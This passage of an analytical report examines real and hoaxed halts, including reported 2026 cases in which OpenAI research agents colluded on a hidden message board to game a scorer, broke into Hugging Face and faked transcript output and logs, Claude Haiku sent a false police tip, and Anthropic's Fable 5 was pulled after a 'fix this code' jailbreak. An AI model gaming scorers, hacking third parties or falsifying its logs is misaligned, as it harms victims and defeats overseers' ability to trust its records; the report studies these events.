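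The shutdown took longer than the check. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported having shut down all work involving the main model's family. They stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed. These were internal research models with no customers to object, and they ran on computers OpenAI controlled.

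### Why some people thought it was a stunt

OpenAI's first statement left a lot out. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure. Three days later, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) said problems were emerging in the company's account. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post when Hugging Face published a 23-page account at the end of the month.

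Some people concluded that the whole thing was advertising. Platformer quotes a social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Others objected only to how OpenAI described the attack. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second, but he didn't deny that there had been an attack.

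No evidence ever supported the theory that the attack was a publicity stunt by OpenAI, and the theory fit the known facts badly. Suspicion was reasonable at first, because only OpenAI could examine the main model and a company that sells AI may benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, so a stunt would have required OpenAI either to commit a real break-in or to recruit its victim into a false police report. The story also made OpenAI look careless. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

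Outside investigators did not publish until late August. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to an extract on beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 agent transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They already had a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would penalise them for obvious cheating.

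The investigation is also relevant to how far officials can trust a developer's logs. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false output of this kind. All the examples the investigators saw were easily noticed tests of the technique. The agents also altered some action logs, but not the ones that supplied the transcripts, and the investigators found no successful edits to the originals. They rarely found agents that seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

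This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's records, but it would help the person who forged the Tern package. If Tern's developer produced clean logs, the forger could cite a real case in which agents had tried to falsify their own logs.

The inquiry was only partly independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and agreed the scope, which mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and excluded how well its safeguards had worked. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, even though one of those models had played a small part in the attack. Their report is strong evidence that the agents behaved as described, but much weaker evidence for OpenAI's account of its own response, which the investigators did not check.

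### Two incidents that surfaced months later

Other real incidents came to light much more slowly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

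In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the case. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who objected to the delay. The tip did no obvious harm because routine filtering marked it as spam, even though nobody knew that a machine had written it.

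### How the times compare

The table shows the time from the event, or from the first publication of a false story, until someone with good evidence explained it to the public or the relevant authority.

| Case | Real or false | What ended the uncertainty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone, 2023 | False | The speaker's correction | About a week |
| Moltbook posts about private channels | At least partly fake | Stewart's check, in the press by 3 February | Under a week |
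| Hugging Face break-in | Real | OpenAI's admission on 21 July | 10 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, independent account | Real | METR and Redwood's report in late August | Nearly 7 weeks |
| Philadelphia police tip | Real | Anthropic's report to the police | About 2 months |
| Medicare portal breach | Real | OpenAI's report to the government | About 3 months |

The false stories took less time to check, probably because Moltbook's posts were public and the forgery was careless, not because fakes are easier to check in general. Anybody could look for the post in a screenshot and find that it didn't exist, while the evidence about the real incidents was on company computers. A fake like the Tern package would also concern private logs that few people could inspect, and its author would take more care than somebody advertising a messaging app. A week is therefore an optimistic estimate for exposing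 a serious fake. The table also leaves out any fakes that nobody has exposed.

Most of the delay in the real cases came before anyone realised that something was wrong. The calculation of how long to keep checking starts at the alarm, so the relevant time for Hugging Face is the day or so that OpenAI needed after its third alert, or the 23 days from its first alert if that counts as the alarm. Even the shorter time depended on the victim having kept good records and answering quickly.

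The independent report came more than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, too late for officials to have waited for it. Members of Congress had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act by the end of July. Anyone who has to decide within hours whether to order a halt will have to rely on the developer, the victim and whatever their records agree on.

### When a real alarm resembles an old hoax

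In February, it was sensible to conclude from Moltbook that stories about agents plotting in private came from people promoting their apps. By May, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in a package store unprompted, and by July hundreds of them were using a hidden message board to coordinate an attack. An official who had learned from Moltbook to dismiss such stories would have ignored reports of the real attack.

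People also gave similar reasons for disbelieving the two alarms. In Business Today's article on Moltbook, Gaurav Sen, the head of an interview-training company, warned that OpenAI and Anthropic encourage talk of imminent human-level AI because it is "free marketing". Five months later, people said much the same about the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier model of staged incidents predicts that Moltbook would make them more sceptical, but nobody has measured whether it did, and distrust of AI companies is older than either case.

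The plotting on Moltbook was all text, and no outsider reported any harm from it. In July, by contrast, a second company had compromised servers, stolen credentials and its own logs of the attack. An official who hears that an AI has escaped could therefore start by asking who else has been affected and checking their records. This would not expose every fake, because an attacker could break into a real victim's systems and blame the AI. It could also miss a real emergency that hasn't hurt anyone yet. On 27 June, for example, all the evidence was inside OpenAI.

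### Covert accounts against data centres

The closest thing to evidence that a foreign state wants to slow American AI by deceiving the public is a June 2026 report from OpenAI, which said that accounts linked to China had posed as Americans and posted against the construction of data centres. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, which makes its report useful evidence. But it needs more data centres, so it benefits if the public thinks opposition to them comes from abroad.

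Researchers see little evidence of a large campaign, and the Georgetown analysts' caution about the reported Chinese links applies here too. Much of the opposition is certainly local. People who live near a proposed data centre worry about their electricity bills, water supplies, noise and the loss of farmland, and they can raise these concerns without help from China. A resident's complaint does not become false because a covert account repeats it. Officials who dismissed the residents as foreign agents would be making the same mistake as those who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing.

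The accounts suggest that somebody linked to China has an interest in slowing a rival's AI, which makes the motive for a staged incident a little more plausible. But they did not fake an AI emergency or try to trigger a halt. Opposing a new data centre might limit how much AI a country can run in a few years, but it doesn't shut down today's systems. People who can pass as worried locals could presumably also spread a forged leak, but there is no evidence these accounts tried.

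## The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an order from the United States government led Anthropic to switch off two AI models already in use. This is the closest real example of officials deciding under time pressure to halt AI models, and it gives some idea of how they would have handled a forged report. It was not an induced shutdown, because nobody has shown that the report behind the order was fabricated, and Anthropic accepts that the technique in it worked.

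### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair software flaws. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards.

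Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power, soon found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were a concern. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

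On Friday senior officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, without reaching agreement. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm, about a day after Jassy's call, it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

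### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration's account comes mainly from its adviser David Sacks, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and from anonymous officials in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's account comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from anonymous people close to the company.

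| Question | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | Grave enough to make "a cyber weapon" usable | Narrow, and it revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find |
| What was the evidence? | A report from a trusted partner, which officials ran past the National Security Agency (NSA) | Officials gave the company only "verbal evidence" |
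| What did officials ask for? | They spent hours urging Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | They set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused and did not take the problem seriously | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |

The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. In both, officials already wanted the model taken down before they sent the letter, and Amodei did not agree to do it. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the company had already read a report it believed was the basis for the order. However, it did not know what the government had added to that report.

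Officials may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) cites a source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear where this suspicion came from, and Anthropic says nobody raised it in the talks about the jailbreak.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad before Amazon's report. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, in a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing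 for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Amazon's report therefore reached people who were already considering such controls, and who might only have asked for a fix if they had trusted Anthropic.

### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, to review the research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that Amazon's team collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The team then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

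A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris argues that defenders need this ability and that Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

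About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. As Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and named American and Chinese models that could do similar reviews. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is good evidence about what other models can do, but not about what Amazon found. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and ran the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, though other researchers could repeat the tests.

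The government's assessment is harder to judge. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the later ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

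### How one letter could do this

The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or a chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

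The letter applied to users inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, most clearly for the models' weights, but notes that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model online. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's prompt "releases" the technology behind the answer, since the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter applied to foreigners from all countries, but one provision it cited concerns military intelligence in a specific set of countries, including China and Russia. Charlie Bullock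 of the legal think tank LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau can impose a licence requirement by letter without their formal approval.

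### Nineteen days to restore access

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard of evidence the department had applied, which tests it had relied on and what would persuade it to lift the controls (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

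Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of the negotiations. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Agency heads then gradually approved further fixes. One secretary, acting on the president's instructions, had imposed the controls in a day, but getting them lifted meant satisfying several agencies that had published no criteria.

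On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies on it (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

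Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, users get an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

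### What the shutdown cost

The published accounts do not quantify users' losses. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it. Most could return to the model they had used the week before. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, quotes a British MP, Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable, but he did not say that any of them were harmed. The same order six months later, or one that covered every Anthropic model, would probably have been far more disruptive.

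Cyber defenders had a stronger complaint, because the organisations with access to Mythos 5 were using it to repair software before attackers found the flaws, and for two weeks they couldn't. Foreign organisations waited longer, since Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. Moussouris argued that the controls did nothing to impede attackers, who could use other models, and added in a July post that the cut-off had inconvenienced but not slowed Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, a Chinese attacker would have lost little from a halt of this length.

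Anthropic seems to have recovered most of its losses. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that between half and three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic disappeared once the controls ended. FutureSearch's central estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion. But Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's October share prospectus lists government actions as a possible cause of lost revenue and disruption.

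The damage to American influence may outlast the outage. Nolan quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who observed that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that allies who rely on American models are at Washington's mercy. A rival state that wants those allies to buy elsewhere could gain more from this damage than from the outage itself.

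### Where a forged report would have failed

A jailbreak would have been hard to fake, because anyone with a Fable account could type in the prompts and see whether they worked. An invented transcript would probably have failed as soon as the NSA or Anthropic tried to reproduce it. This makes a jailbreak much easier to check than the secret transfer in the Tern story. A competent forger would have chosen a claim that nobody could test this way, such as one about a Chinese group that already had access. Officials reportedly believed something like this in June, and outsiders still can't tell why they believed it.

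The channel was also hard to fake. Bessent heard from the head of Amazon, which had skilled researchers and a large stake in Anthropic's success. A stranger with forged evidence could not have reached him this way without first deceiving Amazon. The calls from the other five companies are less reassuring, because it isn't public what those companies had seen, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If they were passing on news of Amazon's finding, all six companies' warnings came from a single source.

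An attacker would have had a much better chance with a real but minor flaw presented as a grave one, because it would have passed any test of whether the technique worked. To expose the exaggeration, the assessors would have had to try the same prompts on other models, since a halt averts little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic said on the evening of the shutdown that it had already made this comparison, so it could be done within a day. If Anthropic's account is right, officials treated a minor flaw as a grave one without anybody trying to deceive them. There is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated, and a company trying to harm Anthropic would hardly have told Bessent that other companies' models were worrying too.

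Anthropic's denials did little to help it. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main issue was the company's "lack of seriousness". But a developer that knows a report is false will sound dismissive, just as one that fails to take a real risk seriously would.

Once officials were convinced, few checks remained that could have stopped a forgery. The decision didn't require a second department's agreement or evidence that met a published standard. The shutdown then went further than the reported flaw could justify. The jailbreak got around Fable's safeguards, but it gave nothing new to the users of Mythos 5, who were vetted organisations that already had a model with fewer safeguards. The worldwide outage also seems to have been intended. According to Axios, when Amodei told Lutnick that the letter would mean taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that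 this was the goal.

A forgery could also have made the restart harder, because Anthropic could train a classifier against Amazon's technique but not against a false claim of Chinese access.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. The first score would have addressed the main dispute in June. But the scale doesn't test whether a jailbreak report is honest, so assessors would still need to reproduce the finding themselves.

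### The case for acting quickly

Officials had good reasons not to wait. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. If the safeguards failed, anyone with a Fable account might have that ability. The technique was simple enough for others to discover, and withdrawing the model after a break-in would not undo the break-in. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it was not a neutral judge of the danger.

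The halt threshold strengthens the argument. Three days after launch, withdrawing Fable would do users little harm. If officials thought a serious flaw could do fifty times as much harm as a halt, a 2% chance that the flaw was serious was enough to justify halting. Given those beliefs, waiting for proof would have been a mistake, even if the flaw later turned out to be minor. Officials also took a day to act, close to the 25 hours recommended in the earlier calculation, though that calculation used invented numbers.

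William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push customers towards foreign alternatives, while loose ones let dangerous technology reach adversaries. Reinsch also argues that companies are wrong to think they can always find a permanent fix.

How far this justifies the order depends on what other models could do. If GPT-5.5 offered attackers the same help, a halt could avert little harm, and the threshold was much higher than 2%. Officials could reply that Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws Amazon had demonstrated, and that the same trick might have uncovered worse ones. That is a fair reason to halt Fable on Friday night while somebody checked, but a much weaker reason to keep it offline for 19 days. Fable had been passing sensitive requests to an older model since launch.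 Officials could have let it return within days if Anthropic had temporarily sent all security and coding requests to that model. This would have been cruder than the eventual fix but much quicker.

The administration's supporters say that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. They may be right, and for a real flaw a short voluntary pause may well have been the better choice. But if the report had been forged, a voluntary pause would have given the attacker the outage even without an order.

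## Hoaxes and forged signals that have stopped trains, flights and trade

Outside AI, people have caused many halts by deceiving those with the power to order them. People used a cheap radio to stop trains in Poland, and telephone calls set off a scare that interrupted Chile's fruit exports. Investigators have not publicly traced any of these false alarms to a state, but the incidents show how far a halt can spread and how hard it can be to fix the underlying weakness.

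### A stop signal that anyone could send

Polish trains carry analogue radios that respond to an emergency signal called radio-stop. When a driver or dispatcher who sees danger presses a button, the radio transmits a fixed sequence of tones, and trains that receive it on that channel brake automatically. The tones don't identify the sender. Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that a simple walkie-talkie was enough to imitate them.

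On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody transmitted a false stop signal around Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 pm, and traffic resumed at around 2 am, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport site. Over that weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions. On the following Tuesday they stopped another 25, as TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported. Brussels Signal (2023) reports that after some trains had halted, the sender played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

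Most of the stops were short. Ireneusz Merchel, who ran the track operator PKP PLK, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that false signals were fairly common and usually delayed passenger trains by less than twenty minutes, sometimes by less than one. When a train stops, the dispatcher contacts the driver to check whether the signal really came from that area. If it did not, Merchel said, trains move again within minutes. The check is quick because staff can find out directly whether the line is safe.

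A court in Białystok ordered three months' detention for a 29-year-old police officer and a 24-year-old acquaintance. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that the police then dismissed the officer. Prosecutors would not discuss the case beyond the charges, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Anyone can play a recording, so the anthem, which made Russia an obvious suspect, is no better evidence of who sent the signals than the tones are.

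Replacing the radios has taken much longer than restarting the trains. Merchel put the total cost at about 200 million zloty (roughly $50 million), most of it falling on the train operators, and promised to speed up the work. By January 2025 there was still no completion date. A letter to parliament from Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, describes two remedies:

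- PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a modified signal that is harder to imitate. It planned to begin studying that modification with its suppliers during 2025.
- A digital radio network will allow PKP PLK to encode the stop signal, which should end the forgeries. The network covered about 1,600 km of track, and a project to equip about 13,800 km was held up while PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

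The old signal meanwhile remained easy to exploit. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a statement by Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes a 57-year-old man who stopped trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Several agencies worked for months before catching him in the act in April 2025. ABW said he had risked a large-scale disaster, whereas Merchel had insisted in 2023 that false signals never affected safety. Both may have been partly right, since a needless stop on open track is very different from one on a bridge.

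The digital network will also bring a new weakness. In June 2026 a failure of the digital radio system stopped trains throughout Germany for two hours, as Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported. Although this was an outage rather than a forgery, it shows that a saboteur who can't imitate an authenticated signal might still stop trains by disabling the network that carries it.

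### Bomb threats and drone sightings

Indian airlines received 680 hoax bomb threats in October 2024, according to PTC News. Rajya Sabha's *Bomb Threat Calls to Various Airlines Across the Country* (2025), a minister's written answer, gives a total of 728 for the year. A wider count that included airports had reached 999 by 14 November, nearly ten times the figure for all of 2023. Aviación al Día (2024) reported that the government told parliament all of them were false.

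Most hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation are sent online, which takes almost no effort. The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) counts 611 posts on the social network X, 281 emails and only 45 phone calls. The threats named more than 600 flights. Onmanorama's *1,143 hoax bomb threats to flights in 2 yrs* (2024) explains that each Indian airport has a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee, which analyses threats and decides how to respond. One person with an X account can name a dozen flights in a minute, and the threat to each flight then has to be assessed.

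Even after many hoaxes, a very small chance of a real bomb is enough to justify landing and searching a passenger plane. Suppose that the landing and search cost $300,000 and that a bomb would do $2 billion of harm, counting the lives lost. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of a bomb is above 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. Even 999 hoaxes in a row cannot show that the risk is that small, because such a run would have about a 5% chance of happening if one threat in 330 were real. A regulator therefore needs a way to pick out the threats that are less credible than average.

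India's aviation security regulator tried to do this in October 2024 by changing the procedure for convening the committees. Indian press reports said assessors would give more weight to the source's credibility, including whether the threat came from an anonymous account that had threatened many flights.

The number of threats fell. The Week's count for November was 51, even though it includes airports. Airlines received 24 hoaxes between 1 January and 25 March 2025, according to another ministerial answer reposted by WebJosh (2025). That is still a rate of about 104 a year, compared with 71 in 2023. The new procedure may have contributed by making hoaxes less rewarding, but police also arrested 13 people in 2024, and the wave may have been a fad that ended on its own.

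A better test of the procedure would be whether each threat caused less disruption. The official figures count threats, not diverted flights or hours of delay, so there is no good evidence that the change worked. The figures also don't show how well the new procedure would work if a bomb were real.

Airports also close when nobody has sent a threat. *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2025) found that drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. Some of the drones were certainly real. Germany's defence ministry confirmed drones over a military base near Munich airport around the time of the first of two closures, which together stranded about 11,500 passengers, according to The Independent. The police did not say where the drones came from. Russian involvement is much harder to establish. The Dutch newspaper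 Trouw reviewed about 60 reported sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025 and found that only four involved confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania and Moldova (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia*). Danish officials could not confirm hundreds of possible sightings by the public (Fortune, 2025), and some of the 500 tips they received in one day were about stars (Newsday, 2025). The wave of Danish sightings began on 22 September, when Copenhagen airport closed for about four hours. At least 109 flights were cancelled and 51 diverted (Peña, 2025, *December Travel Outlook*). Even that sighting is in doubt, because a forum thread, *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, quotes the Danish outlet Zetland as reporting that air traffic controllers saw no drones and that a training plane had flown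 close to the terminal. An unconfirmed sighting may still have been a real drone, but a state that flew a few real ones could then rely on nervous members of the public to raise false alarms.

### Two grapes from Chile

On 2 March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Santiago that he had injected cyanide into fruit bound for the United States and Japan. ADST (2017), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, describes an agitated caller who said he wanted to draw attention to the living conditions of Chilean workers. According to GAO's *Food Tampering* (1990), the State Department thought the call was a hoax, but the Customs Service held all arriving Chilean fruit as a precaution. Three days later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that it was a hoax, and Customs released most of the fruit.

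The caller rang again on 8 March and insisted that the threat was real. The State Department still thought it was a hoax, but the FDA began inspecting 1 to 2% of Chilean fruit. On 12 March, an inspector in Philadelphia found three odd-looking grapes in a crate from the ship Almeria Star. The FDA's laboratory there mashed two of them together and detected about 0.003 milligrams of cyanide, too little to make anyone ill.

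The next day, the FDA suspended imports of all Chilean fruit, told shops to remove it from sale and warned the public not to eat any they had at home. It feared that other fruit might contain a dangerous dose, and could not test every piece without destroying it. Imports resumed after five days under a plan in which inspectors hired by the industry and supervised by the FDA would examine 5% of recent shipments. The FDA had calculated that 10% was necessary but accepted 5% because of the time and cost. The extra inspections lasted until mid-April and found no more cyanide.

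The Chilean Exporters Association estimated the cost to Chile at $333 million, a figure that GAO did not verify. Whatever his motive, the caller helped cause that loss with only a few phone calls and perhaps a syringe. Chilean fruit exports to the United States recovered and reached a record the following year.

It is still unclear how the cyanide got there. A second FDA laboratory, in Cincinnati, tested the mashed grapes and the intact third grape and could not confirm cyanide in either, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995). Researchers at the University of California concluded from experiments that someone must have contaminated the grapes within four hours of the first test, which would mean it happened in the Philadelphia laboratory. *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay* makes the same accusation and adds that the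 white rings on the grapes were probably talc left by a pesticide spray.

GAO hired four outside chemists to review the testing, and they sided with the FDA. Two methods had detected cyanide, and four analysts had smelled it in this sample but not in any of the roughly 1,000 other grape samples. A colleague had prepared the laboratory's own cyanide solutions in a separate place. The chemists thought the cyanide might have escaped as gas on the way to Cincinnati, because a colour change suggested that the liquid had turned acidic. In other experiments, some grapes had retained cyanide for up to 21 days, and some had looked normal for 16 days.

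This is good evidence that the sample contained cyanide, but weaker evidence that somebody put it there in Chile. The inspectors had looked at only about 1,200 of the ship's 365,000 crates. If a saboteur had poisoned one crate and the inspectors had chosen at random, their chance of finding it would have been about one in 300. With 30 poisoned crates, it would have been about one in ten. So either the saboteur had poisoned many crates, the inspectors were lucky, or the contamination happened after the ship arrived. Some people suspected that the FDA had received a tip about which ship to search, but GAO found no evidence of one.

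Chile's interior minister did not wait for an answer before blaming the outlawed Communist Party on television, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nations Watch for Poison Fruit*. The growers and traders sued the United States for more than $210 million, claiming that the laboratory was negligent. An appeals court dismissed the case by seven votes to six, because the law protects officials from damages claims over discretionary decisions of this kind. That protection lets officials act quickly in an emergency, but it also means they don't pay damages for a mistaken halt.

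The cyanide scare over Chilean fruit led to no lasting change in the FDA's procedures, according to *United States Bans Chilean Fruit After Cyanide Scare* (Barrett, 2023). The FDA's *Food Defense Awareness for Front-line Employees* uses the case to teach food workers about the consequences of tampering.

The FDA investigated about 3,800 tampering threats and incidents between 1984 and 1989, and this was the first time it had found that someone had tampered with an imported food that reached the country. An earlier threat had caused a much longer halt. In 1985 somebody wrote to the US embassy in Sri Lanka claiming to have put cyanide in tea. The FDA barred Sri Lankan tea, developed a test for cyanide in it and found none, but did not lift the ban for four months.

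### One letter and one island

On 9 May 2005, New Zealand's prime minister's office received a letter claiming that someone had released foot and mouth disease on Waiheke, an island near Auckland. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries often refuse meat from places that have it. An outbreak could have cost New Zealand as much as US$7.3 billion and eliminated as many as 20,000 jobs, according to estimates in FoodNavigator's *NZ prepares for foot and mouth 'hoax' aftermath* (2005).

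New Zealand's agriculture ministry restricted the movement of animals and risky goods off Waiheke Island, and its staff looked for symptoms of foot and mouth disease. They used a helicopter to check that they had accounted for all the livestock and to find wild goats and pigs (Scoop, *Operation Waiheke Update*, 2005). None of the roughly 12,500 susceptible animals showed signs of disease (Leatherbiz, *No evidence of Foot and Mouth on Waiheke Island*). The police rated the threat as very low, and Australian experts agreed.

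Most trade continued. The European Union and Japan refused only goods from Waiheke, but Mexico closed its borders to all New Zealand meat. A week later, a newspaper received a second letter saying the first was a hoax, and the police concluded that the same person had written both. New Zealand Police (2005) announced that the ministry would lift the movement restrictions by 5 pm on 17 May, eight days after the first letter.

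The second letter was weak evidence by itself, because someone who had released the virus might also have written to end the search. But by then the average incubation period had passed without symptoms. The ministry also kept about ten staff on the island until the fourteenth day, the longest that symptoms normally take to appear.

The episode cost the ministry NZ$1.5 million to NZ$2 million, according to Scoop's *Operation Waiheke officially stood down*. That excludes staff time, other agencies' costs and compensation for farmers. NZ Herald reported a higher, unconfirmed figure of about NZ$1 million a day. If quick controls would have averted at least a tenth of the damage from an outbreak, they were worth the ministry's reported cost at any outbreak probability above about 0.2%.

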